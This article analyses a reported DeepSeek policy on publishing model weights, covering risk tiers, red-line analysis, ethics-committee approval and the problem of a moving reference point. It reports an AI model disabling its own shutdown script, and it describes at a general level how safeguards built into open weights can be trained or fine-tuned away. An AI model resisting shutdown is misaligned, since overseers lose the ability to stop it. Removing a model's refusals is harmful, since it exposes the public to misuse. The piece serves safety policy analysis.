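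Hedlin opposes banning open weights but expects them to need different safety rules from closed models. Hedlin mainly proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin is optimistic that American researchers can build safeguards that users cannot easily remove, though nobody has yet built any that withstand a well-funded attacker. But under this scheme, developers whose models failed the safety tests would lose the payment, even if the government had no new power to block releases. The criteria would have to cover modified copies, because otherwise the government could pay for a model whose refusals users could remove the same day.

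## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy: separate approval for publishing weights

The White House programme does not bind DeepSeek, and nobody in Washington can stop the company from publishing a model. On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its own rules on when it would withhold a model's weights, in a 12-page summary of an internal policy posted to the "transparency centre" on its website. The document was gone by the next day, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), without giving a reason for the removal. Users had already saved copies and shared them on social media.

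DeepSeek opens the document by restating its commitment to open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, keep users' data on their own machines and reduce dependence on any single provider. It presents the policy as a way to manage the risks of open release while keeping these benefits.

### Two channels, four risk areas

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through a website and an API, and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. The policy requires separate approval for each channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model cleared for the website therefore needs another approval before DeepSeek can publish its weights.

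The assessment covers four areas of risk:

- Cyberattacks, particularly large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large populations or people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking here.

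These are nearly the same four risks as in the EU's Code of Practice, which DeepSeek has not signed, except that the Code also covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators have to answer three questions: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Zhao, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, Beijing News). DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

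Once a model's weights are public, its inclinations are weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can change them cheaply, as the Llama 2 experiments showed. Inclinations matter more for loss of control, because that risk includes what a model does when an ordinary user runs it unmodified. For example, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro often disabled its own shutdown script.

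### What a test "without guardrails" leaves in place

DeepSeek promises to test every model meant for open release with its service-side safeguards switched off. This is better than testing only the hosted product.

A model's refusals are in the weights, so they remain after DeepSeek switches off its filters. ChinaTechNews writes that anyone with the weights can run the system "unrestricted". That is true of the filters, but an attacker still has to train away the refusals. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions a test in which DeepSeek trains away the refusals itself or fine-tunes a copy to be better at harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

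On OpenAI's long-form biology questions, gpt-oss-120b scored zero with its refusals in place and 62.5% without them. A test that switched off only outside filters would have produced the score of zero. If DeepSeek used that kind of score to rank a model against its rivals, a model trained to refuse more would look less capable and could fall into a lower risk tier, even though its weights were no less dangerous.

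Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using harmless questions or exercises that models seldom refuse. These tests give a fair idea of what a model already knows, but not of what further training could add.

DeepSeek may run stronger attacks that it has not described in a public summary. For more capable models, the policy prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, and the company can find out whether a safeguard still works only by trying to remove it. A commitment to test fine-tuned copies would have removed the doubt about whether DeepSeek runs such attacks.

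### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each candidate in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can reach only through a controlled interface. The company does this separately for each risk area and does not count a model's overall ranking, as TechNode notes in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre on average could still be the best available at hacking.

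The fullest account of the conditions is Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), written for the technology site Zhidx.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary assessment, including the test without service-side safeguards |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, the test without service-side safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
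| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek examines whether the risk that remains after all safeguards comes too close to a level it considers unacceptable. It takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability the model gives that source. This is the part of the policy in which DeepSeek assesses how dangerous a model is in itself as well as how it compares with others.

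The strictest tier starts at the right level, because an open model that matches the best closed ones offers the same ability without a host's filters and account bans. It could therefore add a great deal of risk even though closed models have already reached the same score.

However, the tiers do not measure how far a model exceeds existing open models. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A new open model that scores 78 would be L2, although it nearly doubles the best open score. If the best open model scored 79 instead, a new one that scored 80 would be L3 for a one-point improvement. DeepSeek's committee could demand more evidence for the larger improvement, but the tier does not require it.

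In every tier, DeepSeek commits to not releasing any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It can then pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Unlearning methods often leave suppressed knowledge easy to recover, so DeepSeek would have to test whether a removed ability could be restored.

### Who approves the release

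DeepSeek needs approval from its AI science and technology ethics committee before it publishes the weights of L2 and L3 models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee also supervises the policy, considers major changes to it and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

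DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those that manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews. That should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to press for a favourable result. But it does less to protect the release decision, because the committee includes people from the model and product teams, whose work depends on releasing models, and every regular member works for DeepSeek. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but the reports mention no outsider with a vote or a veto.

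Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus project, DeepSeek kept the final decision for itself. The process would be more independent if an outside body received the evaluators' results before the committee votes and could publish any disagreement.

### How a moving reference point lets risk build up

L1 and L2 depend on the strongest open model at the time of the decision, and that model changes whenever any developer publishes a better one. Small increases can therefore add up to a large one that nobody assessed in any single decision.

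Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed one scores 60, and DeepSeek's red line corresponds to 58. DeepSeek and a rival then take turns publishing models, each four points better than the last, while the closed models improve just as fast.

| Release | Developer | Score | Gain over the previous best open model | Total gain | Best closed model | Position relative to the red line |
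|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek | 44 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 14 below |
| 2 | Rival | 48 | 4 | 8 | 68 | 10 below |
| 3 | DeepSeek | 52 | 4 | 12 | 72 | 6 below |
| 4 | Rival | 56 | 4 | 16 | 76 | 2 below |
| 5 | DeepSeek | 60 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 2 above |

Each developer can truthfully report a gain of only four points, but together they have raised the best open score by half. The L3 rule never applies, because the closed models stay 20 points ahead. A score of 60 would have put an open model in L3 at the start, when the best closed model also scored 60, but by the fifth release the same score puts it only in L2.

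The L2 rules limit the rise as long as the red line stays where it was. DeepSeek has to run a red-line analysis on each of its three models, and the last one should fail. The requirement to consider staged release limits the rise less, because the company can consider it and decide against it. Committee approval helps only if the members consider more than the latest four points.

The L1 rule does not limit the rise. Suppose the rival publishes a model that scores 60 before DeepSeek has finished its own, which scores 59. DeepSeek's model is weaker than the best open model, so it falls into L1. It is one point above the red line, but the policy no longer requires the analysis that would reveal this. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk still applies, but a routine assessment is less likely to find the problem.

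On The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, released the following month, reached step 17. If DeepSeek had used only this test, a model that averaged step 16 would have been rated L2 when GLM-5.2 was the reference and L1 once K3 replaced it.

DeepSeek does have one way to notice this. Cheng reports that each risk estimate must record five things: the severity of the harm, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the model's marginal contribution to the risk, and its cumulative contribution. In the example, the record for the fifth release could show the committee a total gain of 20 points beside the gain of four. But the accounts of the policy give no limit on the cumulative figure and no starting date for counting it. If the count restarted with each new reference model, the figure would always look small.

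The red line is also less exact in practice than a score of 58. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. Experts can consider things a score leaves out, such as whether an attacker could get the necessary equipment. But their standards can also loosen as models become more capable. Committee members who approved a model that scored 52, and then saw a rival publish one that scored 56 without visible disaster, may find it hard to explain why 60 is unacceptable.

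### The defence of relative thresholds

The main argument for comparing models with one another is that withholding a model protects very little when people can already get a similar one. If DeepSeek withholds a model that scores 59 while another that scores 60 is on Hugging Face, an attacker will download the other model. Withholding would mostly affect researchers and companies that wanted DeepSeek's model for other reasons, such as price or language. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, and it makes the L1 rule sensible in most cases.

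Relative thresholds are also easier to apply. Evaluators can run two models on the same test and see which does better, but nobody knows precisely what score on a biology test would mean that a novice could make a weapon. If a test exaggerates every model's ability to the same degree, the exaggeration largely cancels out when evaluators compare two models, but not when they compare one model's score with a fixed limit.

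The argument works only when the existing model can substitute for the new one. A model that scores one point less but runs on a laptop could reach many more people than one that needs a rack of expensive chips. A model with a lower total score may also be better at one stage of an attack, which matters because attackers can combine models. DeepSeek's separate tiers for the four risk areas reflect large differences between areas, but not differences within an area in running cost or in performance at each stage of an attack.

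The argument also doesn't justify the releases that raised the reference. In the example, DeepSeek's 52 looked like a small advance because of the rival's 48, and the rival's 56 then looked small because DeepSeek had published 52. Each company treats the other's releases as facts it cannot change. That is reasonable for a company whose model is behind the best open one, but a developer about to publish the most capable open model in some area cannot say that attackers already have that level of capability. DeepSeek's policy mostly respects this distinction, since a model enters L2 as soon as it equals the best open one.

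DeepSeek could easily close the remaining gap in L1 by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, even if a stronger one were already public. It might still publish the model, on the grounds that withholding it would achieve nothing. But the analysis would record that open models had crossed the line, which would help the people who have to prepare for attacks and the committee when it considered the next L2 model.

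### Reactions

Developers who use DeepSeek's models first worried that the company would stop publishing weights. Guancha considers this a misreading, given the commitment at the start of the document. ChinaTechNews expects that users abroad might get the most capable models only as a hosted service and have to run older or less risky ones on their own machines. Both may be right, because the policy restricts only models at or above the level of the best open ones, which are the kind of releases that made DeepSeek important.

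Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have also changed course. Guancha reports that they had recently announced they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. This approach changes the model itself and could be combined with DeepSeek's policy, which mainly governs the decision to publish a model.

Liu doubts whether companies in such a competitive industry will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. For DeepSeek, that conflict would be sharpest at L3, because a model that matched the best closed ones would be its greatest commercial success and also the one it had most reason to withhold. The policy would still let it sell access to a hosted version of a model whose weights it considered too dangerous to publish. Whether that income would be enough for DeepSeek to withhold the weights depends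 partly on whether a rival is about to release something similar.

### Disclosure and enforcement

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for release. This would be a change for DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao note in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek did not publish the results.

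DeepSeek has to document an L3 model's safety margin internally but does not commit to publishing the full analysis, according to ChinaTechNews, so the most important evidence may still stay private. It is fair to withhold details that could help attackers. But DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin, the kind of attacker it assumed and the modifications it tried without explaining how to repeat them. Otherwise outsiders will know that a committee found the margin sufficient but won't be able to tell whether a different committee would have agreed. METR had the same difficulty with gpt-oss because OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds.

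Measures after release depend largely on other people's cooperation. Cheng reports that DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about its models and accept complaints through a published contact. Its licences and terms of use are supposed to cover the harms in the policy, though an attacker would ignore them. The standard MIT licence doesn't restrict what people use a model for, so if DeepSeek keeps it, any restrictions on use would have to come from separate terms.

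No outside body enforces the policy as a whole. The EU's AI Act may separately require DeepSeek to assess its most capable models if it supplies them in Europe, but it would not hold the company to its own tiers. Outsiders can compare DeepSeek's releases with its promises, but they need an official text to do so. If they rely on a copy saved from social media, DeepSeek can reply that the document was a draft or that it has since changed the rules. The next model card will provide better evidence of whether the policy is in force, because it should contain the promised confirmation and name the areas DeepSeek tested.
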